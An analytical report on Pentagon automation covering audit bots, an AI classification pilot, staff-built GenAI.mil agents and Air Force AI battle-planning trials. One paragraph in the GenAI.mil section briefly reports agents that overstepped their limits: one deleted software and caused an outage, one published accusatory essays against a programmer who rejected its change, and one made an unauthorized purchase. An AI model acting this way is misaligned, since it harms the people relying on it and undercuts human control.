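### Thirty thousand hours and $4 billion

Intelligent Automation Network, citing DoD official Gregory Little, also credited 43 budget bots with saving the DoD 30,000 hours and reallocating $4 billion in a year. Washington Technology's *DOD bets big on financial data to improve business performance* (2021) reports that Little, speaking at an online event on April 6, 2021, credited the bots only with helping to save those hours. The $4 billion came from a separate project that used machine learning to search for dormant contract obligations, money the DoD had committed to contracts but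 was no longer spending.

People made the final decisions in that project. According to Defense Daily, the software alerted the office responsible for each dormant contract, and staff there checked whether they still needed the money before releasing it. This division of work is sensible because the office is likely to know whether a contractor still has a bill to send.

It is unclear whether the bots saved the 30,000 hours. Defense Daily's account of the same event attributes the savings to language-processing algorithms that freed up labor from predictive maintenance. If the bots did save that time, it equals about 14 full-time jobs in a department with more than 700,000 civilian employees.

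Counting hours saved also leaves out the time it takes to fix mistakes. One branch of the Defense Logistics Agency reported that staff-built bots had completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or roughly 14 minutes per record. If each faulty record took two hours to find and fix, a 1 percent error rate would use up 1,500 of the hours saved, and a 12 percent rate would use up all 18,000.

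### Passwords, changed forms and audit evidence

A bot needs an account on every system it uses. If it uses an employee's password, the system will record thousands of entries under the name of someone who never saw them. A separate account solves this, but somebody has to own it, limit its access and close it when the bot is no longer used. The limits matter because accounting departments guard against fraud by having different people enter an invoice and approve the payment, and a bot that can do both removes that protection.

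The DoD's systems were not ready for bot accounts in 2020. In Nextgov's *Defense is Embracing Robotic Process Automation But It's Not Yet Scaling It*, Eric Hansen of the software company Blue Prism described systems that would not issue a user ID until someone declared the bot male or female. Rachael Martin, who worked on business automation at the DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considered the offices' uneven access to cloud computing a bigger obstacle. Many offices ran bots on desktop computers by default, and the DoD had no shared service to run them centrally. Bots scattered across desktops are also harder to find and update when a form changes.

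The safest course after a change to a form is to rerun the bot on old cases with known answers before letting it post anything new. But bad data can cause as much trouble as a bad script. In Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026), an Army finance official explained that staff had sometimes typed the letter O instead of a zero when entering vehicle serial numbers in a maintenance system. The system registered each mistyped number as a new vehicle, so the Army appeared to own more trucks than it did. A bot copying those serial numbers would have spread the error to other systems.

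The Army discovered the phantom trucks after it combined data from many systems. It now hopes to use machine learning to catch such errors before they reach the accounts. A much simpler rule, which flags any two serial numbers that differ only by an O and a zero, would be enough to catch this one.

Auditors have no reason to reject an entry just because a bot made it. They examine a sample of the underlying events (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so an entry needs a supporting receipt, contract or delivery record. They can also rely partly on an organization's internal controls, such as limits on who can approve a payment. DFAS reports that its fiscal 2025 control reviews resulted in qualified opinions on military pay and financial reporting, meaning that examiners found exceptions. Auditors could still rely on the controls that worked.

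Matching only works if both sets of records are complete, because a bot can list payments that fail to match but not payments missing from its data. In 2021 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the DoD could not produce a complete or accurate set of the transactions it used to correct payments and move money between Treasury accounts.

A more recent audit found a related weakness in Advana, the platform that combines data from 437 DoD systems. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO had not put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana and those systems. If records go missing or change on the way into Advana, every bot that relies on it will work from the wrong data.

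### Nine failed audits

Bots alone have not been enough to get the DoD through an audit. Defense One's *The Pentagon Failed Its Audit Again, But Says Bots Could Change That* (2022) reports that the department already had more than 600 automations when it failed in 2022, and that the Navy had deployed nearly 200 bots. On November 16, 2026, the inspector general reported a ninth consecutive failure.

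Auditors issue a disclaimer when the DoD can't provide enough evidence for them to form an opinion, as Khan (2026) told Congress on behalf of GAO in *DOD Financial Management*. A failed audit therefore doesn't mean that auditors have shown the books to be wrong. The DoD is the only one of 24 major agencies that has never received a clean audit opinion.

Mike McCord, the DoD's comptroller in 2022, thought the priority was to have fewer systems with better controls. Bots are partly a way of putting this off, since many of them copy data between systems that don't connect. The Army has cut its business systems from more than 1,300 in 2019 to about 200, which should remove the need for some of that copying. The DoD as a whole still has about 149 financial management systems, and parts of them run on 50-year-old code.

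In the 2026 audit, 14 of the 25 parts of the DoD that receive their own audits passed, up from 11 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). They hold 56 percent of the DoD's assets. The DoD was using tools from Palantir and xAI, along with its own software, to automate reconciliations and documentation, but the audit result does not show how much those tools contributed to the improvement.

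Congress requires the DoD to get a clean audit opinion by the end of 2028. Tom Harker, the department's deputy chief financial officer, explained how it plans to use bots and AI to do so in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to lean on AI to achieve audit goals* (2026). Auditors will ask for large samples of records. Bots will find the documents, AI will extract details such as the price and invoice date, and the auditors will run their own AI tools on the results. Harker also wants to test whole sets of transactions, which could produce results overnight that once took months. He said the DoD has plenty of accountants who understand the idea but lacks technical staff to carry it out.

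Khan was encouraged by the DoD's renewed effort but pointed out that, for at least two years, the department will prioritize finding evidence for the largest items on its balance sheet over fixing its main internal controls. It could therefore pass the audit in 2028 and still give commanders unreliable figures the rest of the year. Harker similarly criticized sample testing as "non-value-added work" because it helps only with the audit.

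The DoD has a strong reason to hurry, since Harker expects Congress to take away significant sums if it misses the deadline. Testing every transaction could also expose errors that small samples miss. But the DoD will have to find the same errors again next year unless someone fixes the form or system that produced them.

### Who decides that a document is secret

Executive Order 13526 sets three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

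Only an official with "original classification authority" can decide whether to classify new information and at what level, and the DoD has hundreds of them. They record their decisions in security classification guides. A guide might list a missile's range as Secret and its length as unclassified. An engineer writing a report about the missile then looks up each fact in the guide, marks each paragraph and labels the whole document with the highest level it contains.

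The engineer's work is fairly easy to check because a second person can open the same guide. To make a decision, the official must predict what an adversary could do with the information, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. Automating the search through the guides is therefore a much smaller step than automating the decisions in them.

There is a good case for at least the smaller step. AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* reported that Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, urged the military to stop producing its classification guides by hand. Officials must also review classified documents after 25 years to decide whether they should stay classified. A DoD briefing to the Public Interest Declassification Board (2024) warned that the offices responsible had a rapidly growing workload but the same resources.

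The DoD's backlog of paper documents alone is about 140 million pages. At one minute per page, 100 full-time reviewers would need about 11 years to read it.

### The October 2026 pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg issued a memo ordering a small-scale trial of automated classification to begin within six months (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Air Force's top civilian official will run the trial, which will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the DoD's original classification decisions.

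That phrase could mean a searchable library of decisions people have made, or software that makes the decisions itself. Executive Order 13526 gives original classification authority only to officials, and a deputy secretary's memo can't change that. So for now a person has to make the original decision, although software might draft it. If an official approves hundreds of drafts a day, the software will in practice decide most of them.

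In 2023 the Air Force hired Polysentry to develop AI that would apply classification markings, according to The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023). Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reported that on August 28, 2026, the Air Force was still asking vendors what they could offer for ACME, and gave them one week to reply. The rollout had begun by late November, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

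In his memo, Feinberg blames existing procedures for incorrect classifications that restrict access to useful data and slow the release of information to the public. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that these concerns were justified and that automation could help. Troops fighting alongside allies may need information quickly, and an unnecessary marking can keep it from them.

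Wallin also worried that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that a secret could reach an ally with weak cybersecurity before anyone caught the mistake. Declassification adds another risk, because an adversary can combine individually harmless documents to work out something sensitive. Software that judges each page separately would miss this risk, even if it judged every page correctly.

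### Marking too much and too little

The DoD does not appear to have published an accuracy target for the pilot. A single percentage would be a poor choice. Imagine 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 contain secrets:

| | Cautious program | Program that marks nothing secret |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pages it misses | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless pages it marks secret | 4,950 | 0 |
| Pages it marks correctly | 95% | 99% |

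The useless program has the higher accuracy. As with failure prediction, the DoD would need a separate limit for each kind of error.

A missed secret is usually the worse error, because nobody can undo its release. If it does 99 times as much harm as a needless marking, it makes sense to classify any page with more than a 1 percent chance of being secret. Applied to millions of pages, that policy would produce a great deal of over-classification, which is one of the problems ACME is supposed to solve. Under the executive order, however, officials should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to.

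Missed secrets are also hard to find afterward. The cautious program would clear 94,070 pages, 20 of them secret. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of the cleared pages at random would have about an 80 percent chance of finding no secrets. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need to read about 13,000 pages. In accounting, by contrast, a bot can compare every payment with a second record.

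Testers could get a better estimate by running the software on a large set of pages that several experts have each classified independently. Existing markings are too unreliable for this purpose. The Air Force's notice to vendors described high error rates and frequent over-classification, and a model trained on those markings would probably reproduce the same errors.

Wallin questioned how short the pilot seemed to be. A wrong ledger entry may turn up at the next reconciliation, but the DoD may not learn that it has released a secret until an adversary uses it. A few months without a known leak would therefore be weak evidence that the software works.

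## Staff-built AI agents on GenAI.mil

Since March 2026, DoD staff have been able to build AI agents on GenAI.mil by describing in plain English what they want done, whereas an accounting bot follows a script that somebody has to write. GenAI.mil is a website that gives about three million service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. Staff built more than 103,000 agents there in less than five weeks.

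GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini. A pop-up on government computers read "I want YOU to use AI," and people in one Army office wondered whether they had been hacked, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to "incorporate it into your workflows immediately." He also told them to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use," as eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* reported. The more carefully staff verify outputs, the less time they save by using AI.

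### Building an agent without writing code

Google's tool for building agents on GenAI.mil is Agent Designer. Suppose a sergeant wants an agent that turns rough notes from a training exercise into an after-action report, the standard account of what went well and what didn't. Going by Google Cloud's manual for the commercial version, the sergeant would:

1. Describe the job in a chat window. Agent Designer drafts the agent's instructions, which the sergeant can revise by chatting or by editing them directly.
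2. Connect the agent to sources, such as a template and some past reports.
3. Split a complicated job among "subagents", perhaps one to sort the notes and another to write.
4. Try the agent in a preview window, ideally on notes from an exercise that already has a good report.
5. Share it with colleagues, or schedule it to run at set times.

The preview is the only test on this list, and the sergeant decides how thorough it should be.

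When users build their own tools, the person who automates the job also has to do it, which removes one cause of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. The sergeant knows what a good report looks like and will be the first to see the agent's mistakes. Sharing an agent weakens that advantage because a colleague may not know which documents it relies on or what its builder tried. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* presented the ability to share agents with teams "for immediate deployment" as a benefit.

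In the commercial product, owners can by default share an agent with anyone in their organization without an administrator's approval, according to Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*. Administrators can require a review, but the DoD does not appear to have published which setting it uses. Recipients can also ask the agent about files its builder uploaded, including files they don't have permission to open, so sharing an agent can expose the contents of sensitive documents.

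Mike Olness, who manages a DoD program for exchanging technical data with industry, set out other limits in an August 2026 staff briefing. Olness (2026), in *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, explained that agents can also query the DoD's central data platform, Advana, now called the War Data Platform. Some of the uses in the briefing are labeled "visionary", so they may not work yet. The main limits look like this:

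| What the agent might do | Is it allowed? | What enforces the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft from uploaded unclassified documents | Yes | No approval needed |
| Query the DoD's central data | Only data the user may already see | Software permissions |
| Work for other people | Yes, by default in the commercial version | An administrator's setting |
| Process classified, personal or health information | No | A rule for users |
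| Supply the text of an official document | Yes, but a person should review it first | A rule for users |

The last two limits depend on people remembering them. The ban on personal information is also awkward for some common uses. In December 2025, users told DefenseScoop that they were drafting award packages and performance reviews, which are about particular people. To comply, staff would have to remove the identifying details before using the software and put them back afterward.

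### What the authorization leaves untested

The agents have an Authorization to Operate at Impact Level 5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes Level 5 as the highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense) quotes an unnamed official as saying the authorization shows that the agents meet "rigorous security controls" within "clear operational boundaries".

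An agent could meet those controls and still give the wrong cause for an accident in an after-action report. Security assessors can examine the platform, but they cannot know what three million people will later ask agents to do on it. A sergeant can build a new agent on the approved platform in an afternoon, whereas the DoD added ChatGPT only after "months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

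Testing every agent would be impractical. Spending one hour on each of the first 103,000 would have kept about 50 testers busy for a year. But the DoD logs how often people use each agent, so it could test the most heavily used ones first.

The authorization doesn't settle every security question either. Olness warned that an AI tool combining several unclassified datasets can quickly produce classified information. The same problem makes declassification hard to automate, but here an employee could cause it by accident with a single question.

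### How many people use it

GenAI.mil had 500,000 users within a week and 1 million within a month, a Google executive said in *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). Google introduced Agent Designer on March 10 (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*), and by mid-April the DoD had recorded 103,000 agents and 1.1 million agent sessions. At the start of July, the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The DoD added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31.

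Officials have not always made clear whether their user counts refer to daily users or everyone who has ever logged in. On June 12, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Constantin (2026) therefore reported 1.5 million daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

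That figure was almost certainly the total number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil. Two weeks later the CDAO (2026) announced that more than 1.6 million people "have used" it. In September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). About one in six DoD personnel are therefore regular users, which is still a very large number for a tool less than a year old.

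Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported that, according to the DoD's top AI official, GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week. Mazol's total was lower, and a weekly count can't exceed the total, so either Mazol's number was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

The starting figure of 80,000 users is also doubtful. Michael said this was the number of AI users in December 2025, but Mazol gave the same figure for the start of the second Trump administration, 11 months earlier, when staff relied on tools the DoD had built itself.

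The number of agents built is a poor guide to how much work agents do. A session is one person using one agent once, so the average agent had been used about 11 times by mid-April. Popular agents can have thousands of sessions a week, so many of the others must have had very few. The DoD was averaging about 180,000 sessions a week when GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users, so at most one user in seven ran an agent in a typical week. Most people were presumably using the ordinary chatbot.

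### Training came later

The CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) promised free training for all employees. A week after the launch, users told DefenseScoop that they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide. One senior enlisted Air Force leader refused to use the platform until somebody explained which workflows it was for.

According to Michael, 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, and there was a waiting list. That is one for every 30 users, although others may have taken the online courses without being counted.

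It is unclear whether training is compulsory. Olness told staff in August that all users must complete a course on rules of behavior, data security and spotting false output. Yet on December 7, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported that the DoD was still creating some "very basic" but required AI training. By then, officials had clearly singled out only one group, the cybersecurity workforce. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that AI is becoming a mandatory part of that group's training.

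An Army course shows what deeper training might involve. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a 48-hour elective in which 130 students learned how language models work and then built an agent for a real problem. Nearly two-thirds of the students had little or no experience using AI in operations. Their instructor compared the course to basic training, where soldiers take a rifle apart and learn what to do when it jams.

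Giving the same 48-hour course to half a million regular users would take 24 million hours, or more than 11,000 working years. It would be more realistic to require it of people who build agents for others. The Army's account doesn't report how accurate the students' agents were, so it is unclear how much the course improves them.

### A report to Congress in five hours

Michael's favorite example is the reports that the DoD has to send to Congress. There were about 500 in 2000 and 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. Michael described an employee who loads all the relevant papers into GenAI.mil and has it draft a report in five hours. The report would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. If every report saved that much time, the DoD would free up about 130 full-time jobs.

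Michael was paraphrasing what users say, not presenting a measurement. He did not name the report or explain whether the five hours include checking. The work probably divides up as follows:

| Step | Who does it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the papers | Staff | One is missing or out of date |
| Read them and pick out the facts | AI | It misreads a figure or leaves out a finding |
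| Write the draft | AI | It draws a conclusion the papers don't support |
| Check the draft | Staff | They skim it because it reads well |
| Approve and send it | Staff | They pass on an error |

The AI takes over most of the analysis and much of the decision about what goes in the report. Staff gather the information and remain responsible for the result.

Olness advised users to check the AI's citations, search the original documents by hand and have a colleague review the work. Suppose a report contains 300 factual statements and finding each one in its source takes three minutes, or 15 hours in total. If Michael's five hours cover only the drafting, the whole job now takes 20 hours, a tenth of what it took before, so the DoD can check thoroughly and keep most of the time savings. If the five hours include the checking, staff have at most one minute per statement.

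A quick spot check would often miss errors. If three of the 300 statements are wrong, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has a 73 percent chance of missing all three.

Even a full check would miss some errors. Olness considered false correlations more dangerous than invented text, and gave the example of an AI tool's report that attributes a part's failures to a technical standard when a supply problem caused them. Every number in the report could be correct. Checking the statements in a draft also doesn't reveal what the AI left out, and a reviewer who hasn't read the papers may not notice the omission.

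An unnoticed error could be expensive. If the report understated how many spare engines the Army owned, Congress might pay for engines it didn't need. The DoD could send a correction, but it might arrive after the vote. Next year's staff would probably load this year's report along with the other papers, and the wrong number could appear again.

Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, gave a more concrete example in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. He told a short-staffed team to write its report to Congress with GenAI.mil and do the best it could. About a week later, the team told him the report was its best in five years.

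The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not identify the report. But he said the DoD had lost "some really, really good people" in staff cuts and the war with Iran had added to everyone's workload, so without the software, Congress might have received a worse report.

A team with five years of experience is also well placed to spot a mistake in the draft. Its successors, like those at the plants Bainbridge described, may lack that experience and know the subject mainly from the AI's summaries.

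### Complaints and local rules

No serious error by a GenAI.mil agent appears to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because the errors most likely to matter are ones that nobody noticed. In February, DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* also described the DoD as mostly not forthcoming about how people were using the platform.

Users complained about the chatbot in its first weeks. A reservist who used it to draft 60-day training plans found the results acceptable but generic and lacking military terms. A defense official objected that the software drew on stored web pages by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". The official added that an inexperienced user wouldn't know to look for the setting to turn this off.

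The CDAO had advertised the same feature as a way to make false output much less likely. Its usefulness depends on the task. Web pages may stop a chatbot from inventing a city's population, but an officer writing an order needs the current regulation, not a website's summary of an old one. Olness recommended restricting answers to uploaded documents or official data. The complaints predate Agent Designer and several newer models, so the writing has probably improved since, but staff still need to choose the right sources.

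Other users were pleased. An infantry corporal used the chatbot to help write standard operating procedures for his company and said it covered things he hadn't thought of. He had outlined each procedure himself, told the chatbot exactly what he wanted and checked what it wrote.

Some personnel questioned whether troops should use AI for the risk assessment of a rifle range or the weather analysis for a drone flight, and asked who would be to blame if an AI mistake injured someone. Both tasks are paperwork, and an agent could draft either as easily as an award nomination. A rule based on whether a task is office work would therefore treat all three the same.

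The services have mostly made rules about which platform to use. The Navy made GenAI.mil mandatory for all its users, the Air Force began retiring its own chatbot, and the Army kept some of its existing models available. The services have been slower to set policy on what to use the platform for. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Generative & Agentic AI Workshop* (2026) gathered ideas for the service's AI oversight rules from March 9 to 12, and Agent Designer became available to Marines on the workshop's second day.

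This was partly deliberate. Gavin Kliger, the DoD's chief data officer, told Nextgov/FCW that the growth had been "organic" because the DoD provides the tools without prescribing how people use them. Staff often know best which of their tasks to automate. But the usage figures also reflect pressure from leaders, since Hegseth had ordered everyone to use AI daily and Glassman said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil.

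### Officials and skeptics

Michael maintained that GenAI.mil has appropriate guardrails and written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which employees can also misuse and which the DoD also has rules about. He stressed that he was talking about average employees, not troops in combat. The comparison works for forbidden uses, such as uploading classified files, but less well for mistakes, because a browser doesn't write a report that goes out under the employee's name.

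Other officials pointed to testing. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief of the CDAO, praised a team that had been working on "how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability" of workflows that include AI. His wording suggests the team was still developing its methods in the spring, when staff had already built 100,000 agents.

The most popular agents draft after-action reports and estimates of what an operation will require. The main safeguard is human review, and officials expect the user to check each draft before submitting it. If 5 percent of the 180,000 weekly sessions produced a significant error and users caught four out of five, about 1,800 errors would get through each week. Most would be trivial, and people also make mistakes when they write drafts themselves. The DoD would need to count both the agents' errors and people's errors to know whether the agents are an improvement,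 but Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains. He compared the problem to measuring how much time people saved by switching from typewriters to Microsoft Word.

Officials' strongest argument is that without the platform, some personnel would keep using public chatbots for the same tasks, which could expose military information to the companies that run them. An approved platform is safer, even if its output is no more accurate. Andrew Mapes, another CDAO leader, also argued that the DoD is in a race and can't take five to ten years to adopt each new technology, but testing a widely shared agent for a week would not cause a delay of that length.

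Skeptics cited by Breaking Defense point to agents that have gone wrong at companies. One at Amazon Web Services reportedly tried to upgrade some software by deleting it and starting again, which caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent posted essays accusing a programmer of prejudice against AI after he rejected its proposed change to some public code. A third, running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes."

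These agents had permission to delete software, publish text or spend money. An agent that only drafts reports can't do any of those things, so the comparison doesn't justify banning the sergeant's agent. It does suggest that the DoD should look closely at what each agent can do without human approval. Kliger described GenAI.mil as turning from a chat window into a platform that "can run tasks on its own", and Google's commercial version can connect agents to email and other programs.

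The possible harm will also grow as the technology moves to classified networks. In Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), Michael said the DoD started with unclassified work because most users are there, and would then move to classified and top secret networks. By September, Mazol was promising the latest models on those networks too.

A shortage of computing power may force the DoD to be more selective about which agents it runs. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that the department was looking at how to change its approach to agents and that it lacked the computing capacity to put AI into everything. He wanted models that were "fit for purpose", mainly to reduce the cost of running them. However, an agent that is cheap to run can still do poor work on tasks such as writing a risk assessment for a rifle range.

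## Experiments on AI battle plans and on officers' trust in AI advice

The DoD does not appear to have published error rates for the agents on GenAI.mil, but the US Air Force has compared AI battle plans with plans written by military personnel. In one round, it judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans usable, compared with 48 percent of the human ones. Other researchers have tested how West Point cadets and members of the public respond to AI advice that is often wrong. A commander needs to know both how often the software makes mistakes and how often its users notice them.

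### Two weeks in Las Vegas

The Air Force has held at least five trials, usually lasting two weeks, since April 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Typically, six software companies and a team of military programmers build tools for one or more narrow decisions, working alongside the air battle managers who will use them. Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to ExecutiveGov, the battle managers in the first DASH worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new prototypes. Practice could therefore explain part of any improvement.

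In the second round, in July 2025, battle managers had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. One battle manager told DefenseScoop (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025) that a single target might require weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence plane in support and a data link between them. The software read each new tasking and ranked the options, often with an explanation, and the battle manager chose among them.

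The software was much faster than the people, though officials gave different figures for the margin. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said the software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said it was 16 times as fast. Claude said the software produced 10 plans and the people produced three, while the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software produced 30 times as many options. These figures may be for different tools.

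Many of the fast plans would not have worked. For example, Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize some messages, partly because the Air Force's data was poorly organized. Ohlund said the software's error rates were similar to people's, which is impressive for two weeks of programming.

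About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised the figure to more than 90 percent. That one fault therefore caused about two-thirds of the tool's bad recommendations. A software fault can spoil every plan of a certain type, whereas a tired officer may get one plan wrong and the next one right. Programmers can fix such a fault permanently once someone notices it. Until then, a commander may be comparing several plans that all contain the same mistake.

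### 97 percent against 48 percent

The third round, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and its own needs for refueling, intelligence and protection from air defenses. The problems ranged from a standard airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part.

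Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reported the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard. Ohlund said his team had not observed any hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

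Part of the improvement came from better preparation. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and data before the experiment. The company with the best tool put all its data into a consistent format and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The human planners had to remember the same material under pressure and often forgot or misremembered it.

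The simulation did not fully include weather data, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. A tool could therefore have scored 97 percent without having learned to handle clouds, and could still have the fault that Claude described.

The comparison also favored the software, because the Air Force measured its best tool against typical human performance and gave no scores for the other tools. Organizers also chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. But the problems were new to the software too, and in a real war the people on duty may be just as junior. For a commander with an inexperienced staff, 48 percent may be a fairer baseline than an expert's score.

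The word "valid" is harder to interpret. The Air Force does not appear to have published its scoring criteria, the number of plans it scored, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Two plans can both be valid even if one would lose twice as many aircraft. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

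### Linking the tools together

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan a unit can carry out, according to Breaking Defense. Ohlund said that none of the tools in the third round was ready for operational use. In May 2026 the Air Force began linking tools in a round it called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second matched weapons to those actions, and a third built the full courses of action.

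Errors can build up in such a chain. If three tools are each right 97 percent of the time, their errors are independent and no human corrects them, the whole chain is right 91 percent of the time. With 13 steps, it is right 67 percent of the time. A high score on one step is weak evidence that the finished plan is right, unless someone checks the work along the way.

The speed gains continued. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, by Henley, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later, the captain said, the team used the software to complete five or six in the same time, though it had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said his staff were still analyzing the data, and he did not say what share of the plans were usable. The Air Force's account of the next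 round, in July 2026, did not give that share either.

| Round | Task for the software | Reported speed | Machine plans judged usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds; people took about 16 minutes | About 70% for one tool |
| September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under 1 minute; people took about 19 minutes | 97% for the best tool |
| May 2026 | Three linked decisions | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure given |
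| July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | "Significantly" faster | No figure given |

### What the trials left out

The Air Force's accounts of DASH do not describe an enemy who tries to deceive the software, for example with decoys or false radio signals. The experiments used an unclassified approximation of real data, because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months. Using unclassified data let more companies and allies take part, but it leaves unclear how the tools would handle reports that are late, missing or contradictory. The best tool succeeded after extensive data preparation, which suggests that messy data could be a serious weakness.

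Organizers put people under time pressure, but an hour of hard problems does not reproduce the conditions several days into a war. Fatigue would probably hurt people more than software, so a longer trial might increase the software's lead. Deception could reduce that lead if the software processes false data as accurate and an experienced officer suspects a trick.

Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the July 2026 round was more demanding because the rules of engagement changed while operators were working. Ohlund wants future rounds to include ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". These would be more realistic, but a single validity score would be less meaningful because good officers might disagree about which plan to choose.

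### Testing trust with pictures of airplanes

DASH has produced a good deal of evidence about the software's plans, but the published results do not say how many bad plans the operators approved. Researchers have studied that kind of mistake with a much simpler task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person went through the following steps:

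1. They learned to tell friendly airplanes from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail.
2. They completed five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.
3. They saw an airplane with some of its features hidden and had 10 seconds, or 7 in harder rounds, to identify it.
4. They received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.
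5. They kept their answer or changed it.

Each person did steps 3 to 5 ten times. In some rounds no advice came, and the first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

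The advice was right about half the time, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, and the 16 percent figure could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for good judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at telling good advice from bad, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

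People who trusted AI more than average were substantially more likely to follow an algorithm if it was described as extensively tested, but the description mattered less to those who trusted AI less. A good test report may therefore do little to change how a skeptical operator uses the software.

The participants were ordinary adults. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in because using a decision aid to identify an airplane is a job for fairly junior personnel. They also recommended testing people who do military work.

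### The West Point study

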